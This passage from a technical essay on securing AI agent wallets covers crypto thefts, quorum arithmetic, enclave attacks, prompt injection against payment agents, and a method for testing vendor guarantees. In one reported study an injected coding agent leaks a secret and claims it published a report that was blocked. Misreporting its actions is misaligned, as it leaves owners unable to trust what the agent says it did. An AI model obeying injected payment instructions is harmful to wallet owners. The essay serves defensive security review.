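A few days later, Drift (2026) described a much longer deception. People posing as a trading firm had met its contributors at conferences in several countries over six months, and had deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. They also shared a code repository that may have infected one contributor's device, and a test version of a wallet app that may have infected another's. Drift calls these findings preliminary.

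A trusted display could have helped the signers if they misread a request, but if malware controlled their devices, it could have falsified that display too. Drift's advice to treat every device that touches a multisig as a potential target is sensible in either case.

The change of council on 27 March weakened two protections. Rekt reports that Drift replaced four of the five signers and lowered the threshold from three approvals to two. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) says that the new arrangement had no delay, which removed the time to detect and stop a bad change. Rekt's account of the threshold doesn't fully match BlockSec's, which implies that two approvals were already enough on 23 March. The council's earlier on-chain settings should show which is right.

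A threshold of three would have forced the attacker to get one more approval. That might have stopped the theft, but the attacker had needed only about three days to replace the approvals lost on 27 March, so they may have been able to get a third.

The missing delay probably mattered more. SecurityWeek cites a PIF Research Labs analysis that found a new council member co-signed the transfer of control within one second of the proposal. Nobody can review a proposal that quickly, so the second signature was almost certainly ready beforehand. Estimates of how long the withdrawals took range from ten seconds for the main vaults to about twelve minutes in total, too fast for any human to have responded in time.

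Two other Solana lending platforms, Jupiter Lend and Kamino, had 12-hour delays, according to a comparison quoted by Rekt. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* argues that a delay of 24 to 48 hours would have changed the outcome, as would requiring three signatures or having a signer decode the transaction independently. The claim about the delay is too confident, because a delay helps only if someone notices the pending change and can cancel it. But transfers of administrator rights are rare and easy for software to recognise, so an alarm would have had a good chance of working.

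The delay also has to start when the approvals reach the blockchain. If it started when each person signed, an attacker could hold the approvals until the delay had passed.

Solana's developers have since proposed removing durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027 (Brooks, 2026, *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*). Exchanges and custodians that sign offline would have to change how they work. The owner of an agent wallet can get much of the benefit now by putting an expiry time in every approval and having the wallet contract enforce it.

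### Quorum arithmetic

A quorum rule requires *m* of *n* approvers to agree. If an attacker compromises each approver independently with probability *p*, the chance of compromising at least *m* of them is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* approvers from *n*. With five approvers and *p* = 5%, a two-of-five rule fails about 2.3% of the time and a three-of-five rule about 0.12%. Requiring one more approval makes failure about twenty times less likely.

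The table adds three variations. One raises *p* to 30% to represent an attacker who spends months on each approver. Another keeps *p* at 5% but adds a 1% chance that the attacker controls a screen all the approvers use. The last column gives the chance that too few approvers are available if each is away 10% of the time.

| Rule | Fails at *p* = 5% | Fails at *p* = 30% | Fails at *p* = 5% with a shared screen | Too few available |
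|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 30% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9% | 1.2% | 19% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 47% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 16% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Four of seven | 0.02% | 13% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Adding approvers without raising the threshold makes a wallet less secure. At *p* = 5%, a two-of-five rule is about nine times as likely to fail as a two-of-two rule, because the attacker can compromise any two of the five approvers. The extra approvers improve availability, but a company that chooses two-of-five to keep holidays from delaying payments is giving up some security.

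A determined attacker also reduces the benefit of a higher threshold. At *p* = 30%, three-of-five is only about three times safer than two-of-five.

The shared screen matters most for the strictest rules. If an attacker controls the screen that every approver uses, the 2.3% and 0.12% figures don't apply, because a single compromise can produce all the approvals. If the chance of that is 1%, the overall risk is at least 1%, however many signatures the wallet requires. Bybit's signers all relied on Safe's website, so the attackers didn't have to compromise three people separately. The formula, which assumes separate compromises, gives Bybit's three-of-six rule a failure rate of only about 0.2% at *p* = 5%.

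The 5% and 30% are assumptions. Nobody publishes reliable figures on how often attackers compromise approvers, and the rate for any one company depends on how much an attacker could gain. The formula is better for comparing rules than for predicting losses.

### What independence requires

Approvers are independent if compromising one doesn't make it easier to compromise another. This requires differences in at least four things.

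**Devices.** Each approver needs their own device, and no single administrator account should be able to install software on all of them. If a company manages every employee's phone from one console, anyone who controls the console can approve payments.

Giving approvers different brands of phone doesn't help if both phones load the same compromised web page. One approver could use the wallet provider's app while another decodes the transaction with a tool from a different supplier. The second tool must receive the transaction that will execute, not a description copied from the first.

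**Sources of information.** Two directors who rely on the same forged email will make the same mistake even if their devices are secure. One of them should confirm the details through a separate channel. Their screens should also draw blockchain data from separate sources, because relying on one creates the same risk, as with the single verifier in the KelpDAO theft.

**Organisations.** Colleagues share managers, office networks and business contacts. The impostors in the Drift attack met several contributors from one team, and each friendly meeting probably made the next introduction easier. An approver at an outside accountancy firm is harder to reach through the same contacts and less likely to collude with an insider. But the outside firm has its own weaknesses and will take longer to respond.

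An owner can look for shared weaknesses by listing everything each approver depends on, including the device, the app, the data provider and whoever can reset a lost credential. Compromising anything that appears on two lists could be enough for a theft under a two-of-five rule, while a three-of-five rule raises that number to three.

Few small companies can make five people independent in all these ways, but two approvers who use different software and sources of information are often better than five who click through the same page.

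### Whether an automated approver counts

An automated approver doesn't take time off or form friendships that an attacker could exploit, so it could add some independence, but it adds little if it shares the agent's inputs. For example, the hidden copy got past all 15 of Kodathala and colleagues' model approvers, even though the models came from nine companies, because the agent's description contained no sign of the attack.

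The models did catch 96% of requests with look-alike web addresses, even from the agent's description, because the description repeated the suspicious address.

If the approver runs on the same model as the agent and reads the same invoice, text that steers one may steer the other. Suppose an injection steers the agent 1% of the time and the approver accepts 10% of bad payments. If the two failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks succeed. If whatever steers the agent always steers the approver too, 1% succeed, because the approver blocks none of them. The real rate is probably somewhere between, and an owner can't assume 0.1% without testing attacks on both together.

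Asking one model several times is no substitute for a second approver. In the same study, each model judged every request three times with some randomness in its answers, and every model gave the same judgement all three times on at least 91% of requests.

Automated checks can also miss attacks on parts of the process they don't monitor. Bybit had AI-based threat detection systems. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point as saying that the systems struggled with an attack on the steps before a transaction reaches the blockchain. They probably didn't monitor a supplier's developer machine or website code. A program that inspected the final transaction might have detected that it did far more than transfer ETH.

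An automated approver is therefore most useful if it runs on a different model from the agent, reads the exact transaction and the owner's own records, and never sees the stranger's text. It should be able to block a payment but not count towards the quorum. Suppose three people and two automated approvers share a three-of-five rule, and both automated approvers use the agent's model. An attacker who steers the model has two approvals and needs only one person. If each person has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%. If the rule instead requires two of the three people and lets the automated approvers only block, the attacker's chance falls to about 0.7%. Microsoft's approval design similarly doesn't accept a language model's output where it requires human approval.

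### Why keep approvers at all

The Bybit and Drift thefts show that a quorum can approve a theft, but getting that approval can take a lot of work. The people behind the Drift theft spent six months on it and put more than $1 million into the exchange. Hiding text on a web page to steer an agent costs almost nothing. If a wallet requires human approval for unusual payments, many attackers who could steer its agent still couldn't get those payments approved, and few would spend six months trying to steal $10,000. Attacking the approval software can still be worthwhile when the wallets are small, because one compromised supplier can give access to many of them at once.

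Removing people from the process has its own risks. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that Binance's connected wallets pay out with no person involved. In the October theft, the exchange's own systems signed the attacker's transactions, and most of the money left in about twenty minutes. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attackers had reached wallet engineers' devices with help from a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools. Nobody can review every withdrawal from a large exchange, but a rule that holds any unusually large total until a person approves it might have slowed the theft, provided the attackers couldn't also change the rule.

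Approvers are worth keeping as a way to stop bad payments, but the maximum loss has to come from limits that they can't waive on the spot:

- **Amount.** The wallet contract caps total payments in any 24 hours, whoever approves them.
- **Type of action.** An approval for a payment can't change the wallet's code, approvers or allowlist.
- **Expiry.** Each approval lapses within minutes, and a change of approvers cancels all outstanding ones.
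- **Delay.** Large payments and payments to new recipients wait after the quorum has approved them.
- **Cancellation.** Someone outside the quorum holds a key that can cancel pending payments and freeze the wallet but can't spend. A thief who steals this key can disrupt the business but can't take the money.

The person with the cancellation key needs a different interface from the one the approvers use, because Safe's altered page could have shown a pending theft as a routine transfer throughout the delay.

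Suppose a company keeps $200,000 in its wallet. The contract allows at most $10,000 in immediate payments in any 24 hours, and anything larger waits 48 hours. An attacker who controls all five approvers starts stealing, and the company takes 36 hours to notice and freeze the wallet. The attacker gets $10,000 at the start and another $10,000 a day later. The larger payments are still waiting, so the company can cancel them. The loss is $20,000, as long as the contract enforces its limits and the cancellation key is safe. If nobody notices the theft for 48 hours, the attacker can take the full $200,000.

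## When the attacker can change the rules, keys or code

In the last example, the company's maximum loss of $20,000 depended on a $10,000 daily cap. An attacker who could raise that cap to $200,000 would take everything in one payment that passed every check. A threat model therefore has to list everyone who can change the rules, the keys or the code that enforces them.

### Who can change what

| Change | Who can usually make it | What an attacker gains |
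|---|---|---|
| Raise a cap | Anyone with the administrator's login or policy key | Larger payments pass |
| Add a payee | Anyone who can edit the allowlist | Payments to the attacker pass |
| Replace a key or an approver | Whoever holds the owner's key | The attacker becomes an authorised signer |
| Update the wallet contract | The contract's administrator | Any rule can disappear |
| Restore a lost account | Whoever controls the recovery email or backup phrase, or the provider's support staff | The attacker gets the owner's powers |

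Privy, which supplies wallets to app developers, gives several of these powers to one role. A wallet's owner can change its policies and signers, transfer ownership and export the private key. The owner can be a group of keys. For apps that need to change a wallet while its user is offline, Privy recommends a group that includes the user and the app's server, in which any one key can act as the owner. An attacker who breaks into the server can therefore raise a cap without the user's key.

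When an attacker needs only one of several routes to change the rules, the rules are no stronger than the weakest route, and every extra route adds risk. Suppose the yearly risk of compromise is 1% for the owner's hardware key, 2% for the app's server, 1% for the contract's administrator and 5% for the recovery email. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 8.8%. A perfect hardware key would lower it only to 7.8%, while cutting the email risk to 1% would lower it to 4.9%.

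Approval by email can also be insecure. MetaMask requires the owner's approval to raise the outflow limit, and owners who sign in through a browser get the request as an email link. If opening the link is enough to approve, an agent that searches the owner's inbox for invoices could approve its own request. The owner should use the phone app or keep those emails out of the agent's reach.

### Stealing a key and asking for signatures

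An attacker who copies a private key can sign anything with it from any computer, even after the owner has cleaned the infected machine. One who can only request signatures has to get each request past the gate, and loses access when the owner revokes the credential. Requesting signatures can still be enough to steal funds if the gate's rules are weak. The KelpDAO attacker never had the verifier's key, but got the signature that released $292 million.

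The place where the owner keeps the key determines what an attacker gains by running code on the agent's machine.

| Where the key is | What the attacker gains | Who else could defeat the rules |
|---|---|---|
| On the agent's machine | The key, and with it everything the key controls | Anyone who can read the machine or its backups |
| In a provider's enclave | Signatures that the policy allows, until revocation | Anyone who can change the policy, export the key or replace the enclave's code |
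| Split among several parties | One share, and signatures that the other parties agree to | Enough of the parties acting together |
| Behind a smart-contract wallet | Payments that the contract allows, until revocation | Whoever holds the owner's key or can update the contract |

MetaMask's recovery-phrase option is an example of the first arrangement. MetaMask tells users to put the phrase in an environment variable, a setting that the agent's software reads when it starts. The software can encrypt the stored phrase, but the password can also be kept in an environment variable, and malware that reads one variable can usually read the other.

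Malware can arrive in an ordinary software update. In December 2024 an attacker took over an account that could publish @solana/web3.js, a popular code library for the Solana blockchain, and released two versions that stole private keys. The library's maintainers said the theft affected programs that handle keys directly, such as bots, and generally not wallets that keep the key away from the library. The malicious code ran with the same permissions as the program that loaded it, so the attacker didn't have to write a convincing prompt. An agent that installs its own packages or plugins gives attackers more chances to do this.

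An enclave is isolated hardware meant to keep its memory secret even from the host's administrator. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how Turnkey runs its signer and policy engine in separate enclaves. The signer accepts a decision only if the policy engine has signed it, so malware on the host can't forge one. AWS says an attacker who takes over the agent can't bypass the policy or extract the key. Turnkey's chief technology officer co-wrote this account, which doesn't report an independent test.

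The design also limits who can replace the gate's code. When an enclave starts, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement containing digests of the software. Several Turnkey operators each build the software from source and compare the digests. The enclave can't start work until enough of them have supplied their shares of a master secret, so no single engineer can install a gate that approves everything. But if the operators all copied their source code from one compromised account, they would get matching digests for the same malicious program.

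Coinbase uses enclaves in a similar way. AWS says of this system that the signer must not "blindly sign every authenticated request", because someone may have stolen the developer's credentials. The signer therefore checks the destination and amount first. Coinbase also lets developers export their private keys. An attacker who stole a credential that allows export could take the key itself, and no policy would apply after that. Privy's enclave applies policies to key export as well as to payments, so an owner can forbid export. The owner must also keep the credential that changes the policy off the agent's machine.

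Even with an enclave, the agent's machine has to store something that identifies the agent. MetaMask's software saves its session in a file with restricted permissions. This keeps other users of the computer out, but probably not malware running under the agent's own account.

Cobo's wallet splits the signing key into shares held by different parties, who use multi-party computation to sign jointly without ever assembling the key, so there is no complete key to steal. If the other parties automatically sign any request that fits the policy, an attacker on the agent's machine can get the same payments approved as with an enclave. Splitting the key mainly protects against a break-in at one of the parties, and it protects much less if one cloud administrator can reach enough shares to sign.

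Crossmint's wallet contract recognises an owner key and an agent key, and Alchemy reports that the agent key sits in an enclave. Even if an attacker extracted the agent key, the contract would still enforce its limits. Anyone holding the owner key can change those limits, so the owner key should never be on the agent's machine.

### Attacks on enclaves

Enclave guarantees usually assume that nobody tampers with the computer's hardware. Two attacks published in 2025 show that tampering takes little equipment. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. In the Battering RAM attack, the interposer maps several addresses to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach data that the processor should protect.

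*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the other attack, which only records memory traffic. It uses an interposer that hobbyists can build for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The server processors the researchers attacked encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which let them recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. On Intel machines they extracted a key used to certify attestations, so they could pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave. On AMD machines they recovered signing keys for ECDSA, the signature method that Ethereum accounts use.

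AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that Intel says can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel told them it couldn't change the encryption on current processors with an update.

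An enclave in a guarded data centre is harder to attack because someone has to install the interposer. The attacker would most likely be an insider, or the operator of a server that nobody else supervises. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes between protecting memory, proving which software is running and proving who has physical custody of the machine. An attestation can prove which software is running without proving who has custody. Wallet owners should therefore ask where the provider's machines are and how the provider checks this. Both attacks targeted Intel's and AMD's technologies, so they don't show whether AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which Turnkey and Coinbase use, have the same weakness.

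*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on the first AMD server processors to support the company's SEV-SNP enclaves. The attacker starts with full control of the host's software and firmware. The processors sign attestations with a key derived from a secret seed and the firmware version, so a flaw in old firmware shouldn't expose the key for a new version. But anyone who has the seed can compute the keys for every version.

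One of their two methods recovers the seed one bit at a time. The attacker permanently sets a stored bit to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether the derived key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole seed and can forge an attestation for fully updated firmware. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a malicious host, so an owner who relies on these older processors shouldn't treat an attestation as proof of which code is running.

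### One agent with a wallet and remote access

An attacker doesn't need to break an enclave if the agent can already reach the machine that stores the rules. *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (x402warden, 2026) examined AgentKit, Coinbase's software for building agents that use wallets. In the configuration tested, the same agent could transfer tokens, grant practically unlimited allowances and use SSH, a standard way to run commands on another computer. AgentKit had no built-in step asking a person to confirm these actions.

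x402warden told the agent to send 0.00005 ETH to a chosen address "immediately", and the agent made the payment on a test network. The order arrived as a user's message, so the test demonstrates the missing confirmation but not how often text hidden in a web page would succeed. The published evidence consists of transfers, with no example of a hijacked SSH session.

According to x402warden, Coinbase validated the report, paid a $2,000 bounty and rated the severity as medium. x402warden disputed the rating because the problem extended beyond the wallet. The right rating depends on the deployment. If the agent holds $20 and has no SSH access, an attacker can take $20. If the agent can use SSH to reach the server that holds the recovery phrase or the policy key, an attacker can use an injection to steal a key or change a rule, and the payment cap no longer limits the loss. Requiring confirmation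 for payments wouldn't prevent this unless the requirement also covered SSH. It is safer to give payments and SSH access to separate agents with separate credentials.

### An agent that asks for a higher limit

An agent may have a good reason to want a higher limit, such as a $2,000 invoice to pay under a $500 cap. The gate should still treat the request as an attempt to change the rules, whatever reason the agent gives. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this in a gate that checks every action with a solver.

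The gate keeps three numbers: the total spent *o*, the daily limit *ℓ* and the agent's privilege level *p*. They start at 0, 500 and 1, and two rules must hold after every action:

- *o* ≤ *ℓ*
- if *ℓ* ≠ 500, then *p* ≥ 10

With some example requests, a session might run like this:

| Request | *o*, *ℓ*, *p* if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 300 | 300, 500, 1 | Allow |
| Raise the limit to 1,000 | 300, 1,000, 1 | Refuse, because the privilege level is below 10 |
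| Pay 250 | 550, 500, 1 | Refuse, because the total would exceed 500 |
| Pay 200 | 500, 500, 1 | Allow |

The refused request leaves the limit at 500, so the agent gains nothing by asking and then paying as if the request had been approved. In trials with five models, this gate made the right decision every time, while the accuracy of a language-model reviewer ranged from 43.3% to 100%. Wu and colleagues present these trials as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a broad benchmark.

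The second rule protects the limit, but neither rule protects the privilege level, *p*. If any action could raise *p* to 10, an attacker would take it and then raise the limit. A membership token reportedly widened the transfer privileges of Grok's wallet in this way. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can't write to the rules or the stored numbers. In a real wallet, somebody has to enforce that by keeping the administrator's credential where neither the agent nor its machine can use it.

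The rule is also too strict, since it stops the agent from lowering its own limit to 300. A better rule would require privilege only to raise the limit. MetaMask's mode switch similarly applies the stricter Guard Mode at once but requires the owner's approval for the looser Beast Mode. Under such a rule, an attacker could set the limit to zero and stop the agent's work, but the owner would lose time rather than money.

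### Isolating the gate from the agent

Separate credentials don't help if the agent can take over the program that checks them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines that the hardware isolates from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Every file and network request goes through the supervisor, which checks it against the owner's policy.

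The agent gets only fake credentials, and the supervisor inserts the real ones into requests that the policy allows. An attacker who controls the agent's whole operating system can therefore use a credential while the intrusion lasts but can't read it directly from the supervisor. An approved website might still reveal the real credential by repeating it in its reply.

The supervisor also sends its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It opens each new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded the connection. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor, the rules and credentials are no longer protected, but the earlier records survive.

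Abdollahi and colleagues tested a prototype on a small development board because no commercial processor yet supported the design. Across 12 agent tasks, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and to 95.0 with the outside log. These figures are approximate, but a few extra seconds would matter little for an agent paying invoices.

Airlock's guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks or the misuse of services that the policy allows. If the policy allows the wallet provider's website, a hijacked agent can still use the site to pay the attacker. The wallet therefore also needs its own payment gate, with an administrator credential that Airlock doesn't supply to the agent.

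### Delays and revocation

Separate administration fails if an attacker steals an administrator's credential, so increases in spending caps should also take effect only after a delay. Suppose an attacker steals the policy key and raises the cap for any 24-hour period from $500 to $50,000. With a three-day delay, an owner who notices and cancels the change within two days loses at most $1,000. Without the delay, the attacker can take $50,000 immediately.

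The delay has to cover every change that weakens the gate, including new payees, new signers, contract updates and account recovery. It also has to cover any reduction of the delay itself. If an administrator can shorten it from three days to zero at once, an attacker will do that first. The wallet contract should enforce the old delay before a shorter one takes effect. Drift Protocol removed its delay shortly before the theft described earlier. Tighter limits and emergency freezes should apply immediately.

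The owner also needs to know that revocation works, and can test it by copying the agent's session to a second machine, revoking the session and trying to pay from both machines. The owner should then submit a transaction that the agent signed before the revocation, since some systems will still execute it. If anyone has exported the private key of an ordinary account, revoking the agent's session won't stop them from spending the money, so the owner has to move it to a new account.

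### Rules that nobody can repair

A cap in a wallet contract that nobody can update survives a stolen policy key, a dishonest provider and a compromised server. But nobody can correct a mistake in the contract either, such as a mistyped payee address or a cap too low for next year's invoices. Wu and colleagues concede that a gate proves compliance only with the rules its authors wrote, so an attacker can exploit an omission.

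Hardware has the same problem. The first step of Shen and Qin's attack uses a flaw in boot code that the rest of the system was meant to rely on. AMD cannot change this code after manufacture, so the flaw will remain in those processors.

The objection is strongest against complicated rules. A cap on one token takes little code, so an auditor can examine all of it. A rule that depends on prices or a list of exchanges will probably need changes. An owner can make the simple cap permanent and keep the more complicated rules in a gate that can only restrict payments further, so a mistake or break-in at the gate can't raise the cap.

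If the contract can't be changed, the owner still needs a way to withdraw the money in case the contract turns out to be faulty. The contract can let a separate owner key move the whole balance to a new wallet after a delay, with a second key that can only cancel the move. An attacker could also use this exit to steal the balance, so it needs the same protection as any other rule change. Without an exit, the owner should keep no more money in the contract than they could afford to lose to a bug.

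## How to test a claimed guarantee

Suppose a company is about to buy an invoice-paying agent that comes with this claim: even if fully compromised, it can pay only approved suppliers, at most $2,000 a day, with a manager's approval above $500. The agent would pay about 20 suppliers by bank transfer from an account that holds $40,000. The company compares its payments with the suppliers' statements every two weeks, so a theft could go unnoticed for that long. A reviewer can test the claim in six steps:

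1. Restate the claim with its attacker, trusted components and maximum loss.
2. List every input and every person who can change something.
3. Give the attacker each capability in turn, then in likely combinations.
4. Record each result as prevented, bounded or not covered.
5. Calculate the remaining loss.
6. Decide whether the owner can bear it.

The labels in step 4 follow Ghosh, who sorts the outcomes of Proof-Gated Signing the same way. An attack is prevented if it takes nothing, bounded if it takes money but can't take more than a stated limit, and not covered if the guarantee sets no limit.

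### Restating the claim

The reviewer first has to ask the seller what the terms in the claim mean. "Fully compromised" could mean that an attacker writes the invoices, or that an attacker controls the agent's computer and every password on it. The seller says it means that the attacker chooses every payment the agent requests. "Approved suppliers" could refer to names or account numbers. In this case, the gate checks the name, and a payment program then takes the account number from the supplier's record. The $2,000 cap applies to each calendar day, and a manager's approval doesn't raise it.

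The claim gives no total. Two weeks can span 15 calendar days, so the cap allows a loss of $30,000 if the company can't recover any of the payments.

Next, the reviewer lists who can write or change what:

| Who | What they can write or change |
|---|---|
| Suppliers, and anyone posing as one | Invoices and emails about new bank details |
| The agent | Payment requests, emails from the accounts mailbox, and the note the manager reads with each request |
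| The accounts clerk | Account numbers in the supplier records |
| The manager | Approvals, and new names on the supplier list |
| The administrator | The cap, the approval threshold and everyone's access |
| The seller's engineers | The gate's code |
| Anyone with the bank login | Payments that skip the gate |

This list shows two problems before any testing. The manager, who is supposed to check payments, can also add the suppliers who receive them. The bank login works without the gate, so the agent's computer must never store it.

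### Seven tests

The reviewer tests a copy of the system by sending payment requests directly to the gate. They don't need to write a successful injection, because the guarantee is supposed to hold even when the attacker chooses the requests.

| Capability | Test | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the agent to propose any payment | Request a payment to an unlisted supplier, then a second payment of a bill already paid | The gate refuses the first and makes the second | Prevented for unlisted names, bounded for listed ones |
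| Change conditions after the check | Edit a supplier's account number after the gate approves a payment | The money goes to the new account | Bounded |
| Mislead an honest approver | Send the manager a false $1,900 invoice in a real supplier's name | The manager approves it | Bounded |
| Take many small amounts within the rules | Request five payments of $400 to one supplier | The gate makes all five without asking the manager | Bounded |
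| Supply the data the gate reads | Email the clerk new bank details for a supplier | The clerk updates the record, and the gate pays the attacker | Bounded |
| Compromise approvers or their devices | Use the manager's phone to add a supplier and approve its invoices | The gate pays the new supplier | Bounded |
| Change the rules, keys or code | Raise the cap with the administrator's login | The gate pays out the whole balance | Not covered |

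In six of the seven tests, the company can lose up to $30,000 in two weeks, because only the daily cap limits the loss. The supplier list and the manager make some thefts harder but don't lower that maximum.

A single $2,000 payment would need the manager's approval, but the threshold applies to each payment separately, so an attacker can take the whole daily allowance in five payments of $400 without alerting anyone. The tester should also send those five requests and a sixth at the same moment, to check that together they can't exceed the cap.

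The changed bank details break the promise to pay only approved suppliers. The supplier's name is still on the list, so the gate works as designed and sends the money to a stranger. A digital signature on the supplier's record wouldn't help if the clerk signed it after reading a forged email. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a study of when an agent's system can reuse an earlier safety check, makes the general point that a signature proves who issued a rule but not that the issuer's judgement was right.

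An attacker who compromises the manager can take little more money than they already could by splitting payments. The manager's power to add suppliers matters more, because the attacker no longer has to deceive the clerk.

Another test needs no attacker. The tester lets the bank complete a payment but blocks its confirmation, then checks whether the agent pays again. Wang includes the same case for refunds, where the safe response is to look up whether the first refund went through.

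### Likely combinations

Mao and colleagues look for combinations systematically by asking, for each pair of layers in a system, whether an attacker who has compromised the first could cause harm at the second while bypassing the second's defences. In the invoice system, the most worrying pair is the agent and the supplier records. The agent can't edit a record, but it can send email from the accounts mailbox. An attacker who steers the agent can make it forward the false bank details to the clerk with a note that the supplier confirmed them by phone. If the clerk believes the note, five $400 payments a day go to the attacker's account. After two weeks the attacker has up to $30,000, without stealing a password or dealing with the manager.

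Another combination depends on password resets. If the administrator's reset code goes to the manager's phone, whoever steals the phone can raise the cap as well as approve payments. Separating the two roles then provides no real protection, and the possible loss is $40,000.

### A claim that is true

Without any change to the product, the seller could truthfully say this:

> If an attacker chooses every payment the agent requests, the gate will pay out at most $2,000 per calendar day, to the accounts in your supplier records. The attacker can take all of it without a manager's approval by keeping each payment to $500 or less. We assume the attacker can't change the cap or the gate's code, or use your bank login. We don't promise that the records are correct or that you owe the money. If you take two weeks to notice a theft, you could lose $30,000.

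If the company needs $25,000 of the $40,000 for wages, a $30,000 loss would leave it unable to pay its staff. Its ordinary invoices come to about $5,000 a month, so it could add a cap of $6,000 in any 30 days without disrupting them. The most it could lose in two weeks would then be $6,000, unless the attacker can change the caps. To limit the loss in that case too, it could keep only $10,000 in the account the agent uses and put the rest where neither the agent's system nor its administrator can reach it.

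Other changes make a theft less likely. The manager's threshold could apply to the total paid to each supplier over any seven days, which would catch the split payments. The gate could approve an account number instead of a name, and the clerk could call the supplier at the phone number in the signed contract before changing an account number. The manager should no longer be able to add suppliers. The reviewer then has to repeat all seven tests, because a change that closes one gap can open another.

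### Cobo's claim about prompt injection

The same procedure works on a published claim. Cobo, the wallet company, tells customers that a prompt injection "cannot change the contract address in the policy check". Cobo says this is because its policy engine, the wallet's gate, reads only the contract address, function and parameters in the transaction request, not the agent's reasoning or the text the agent has seen.

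Because of this separation, the engine still applies its stored $500 limit even if a stranger convinces the agent that the real limit is $10,000.

But the agent writes the request, so an injection can make the engine check the attacker's contract address, although it can't change the rule the engine applies. Cobo's sentence is misleading on its own, but the rest of the page explains the protection properly. The engine blocks the transaction if the address isn't on the allowlist, and Cobo says that the attack succeeds only if the malicious destination is already an allowed target.

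An injected agent could lose money even if every destination on the allowlist is honest. It could make a terrible trade on an allowed exchange, for example by accepting any price and letting the attacker profit from a sandwich attack. Spending limits would then determine how much it could lose. According to Cobo's *Policy engine*, the engine can enforce these limits over periods from one hour to 30 days. It also checks requests to sign messages, which Ghosh's gate doesn't cover.

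A test also has to establish where the rules come from, which is harder. In Cobo's system, the agent proposes them in a document called a pact, which sets budgets, allowlists and the conditions for ending the agent's authority. The owner can approve, reject or change the pact. Cobo says the agent's credentials can't modify the rules once the pact is active. But until the owner pairs the wallet with Cobo's phone app, the agent counts as the owner and its pacts take effect automatically. During that time, an agent compromised by prompt injection could propose a pact that allows the attacker's address and then pay the attacker.

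After pairing, the owner can see the proposed allowlist before approving it. The approval screen also shows the agent's explanation of what it wants to do and why, so an attacker who controls the agent can use that text to make a bad allowlist look reasonable.

| Attack on a Cobo wallet | Record |
|---|---|
| Text that argues with the engine's limits | Prevented |
| A payment to an address outside an approved pact | Prevented |
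| A harmful transaction with an allowed contract | Bounded, if the pact has a spending limit that counts it |
| A harmful pact that the owner approves | Not covered |
| A harmful pact before the owner pairs the app | Not covered |

A more accurate claim is that, once the owner has paired the app and approved a sound pact, an injected agent can't get a transaction signed if it breaks the pact's rules. The agent can still choose any transaction the rules allow. This is a useful guarantee, and an owner can strengthen it by pairing the app before putting money in the wallet.

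### Measuring harm

Sellers often support their claims with test results. The first thing to check is how the testers decided that an attack had failed. A gate's log records the gate's decisions, which may differ from what happened.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, asked a coding agent to upload a report to an approved service. Injected text instructed it to include a secret. The agent ran in a sandbox with no network access, so a separate program sent approved requests on its behalf. That program checked each request's destination but not its contents. In both runs of this attack, it approved the upload and delivered the secret. The researchers confirmed this by examining what the server received.

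Even so, the researchers' first method of detecting leaks missed some. In a follow-up, it found five encoded copies of the secret, but a later check that decoded more of the messages found another three, so some runs they had recorded as safe had leaked. The agent's own statements were even less reliable. In another experiment, a stricter gate blocked four uploads, and each time the agent said it had published the report.

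The reference text on a bank transfer can carry data in the same way. In one NOMOS test, an injection was designed to leak details of the user's scheduled payments in the message attached to a $0 transfer. The gate blocked the transfer because the recipient was unknown, but Yu and colleagues note that the same message to a known payee would pass. A test that measures only stolen money would miss this leak.

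The definition of harm also has to be independent of the rule under test. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest with $6,500 in prizes against payment agents based on 14 models. Where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without a gate and in none of 69,297 runs with one.

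This is good evidence that the gate enforces its list of recipients. But Uchibeke counted a payment as harmful only if the recipient wasn't on that list, so the test couldn't detect an unwanted payment to someone who was. Five payments of $400 for a bill the company had already paid would count as harmless. The gate let payments through in 25,370 of the runs, all of which began with a message from an attacker. Uchibeke, whose company sells the gate, acknowledges that a payment to a permitted recipient isn't necessarily legitimate. Ghosh avoided this problem by measuring the money that reached the attacker's accounts.

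### Attacks that never had a chance

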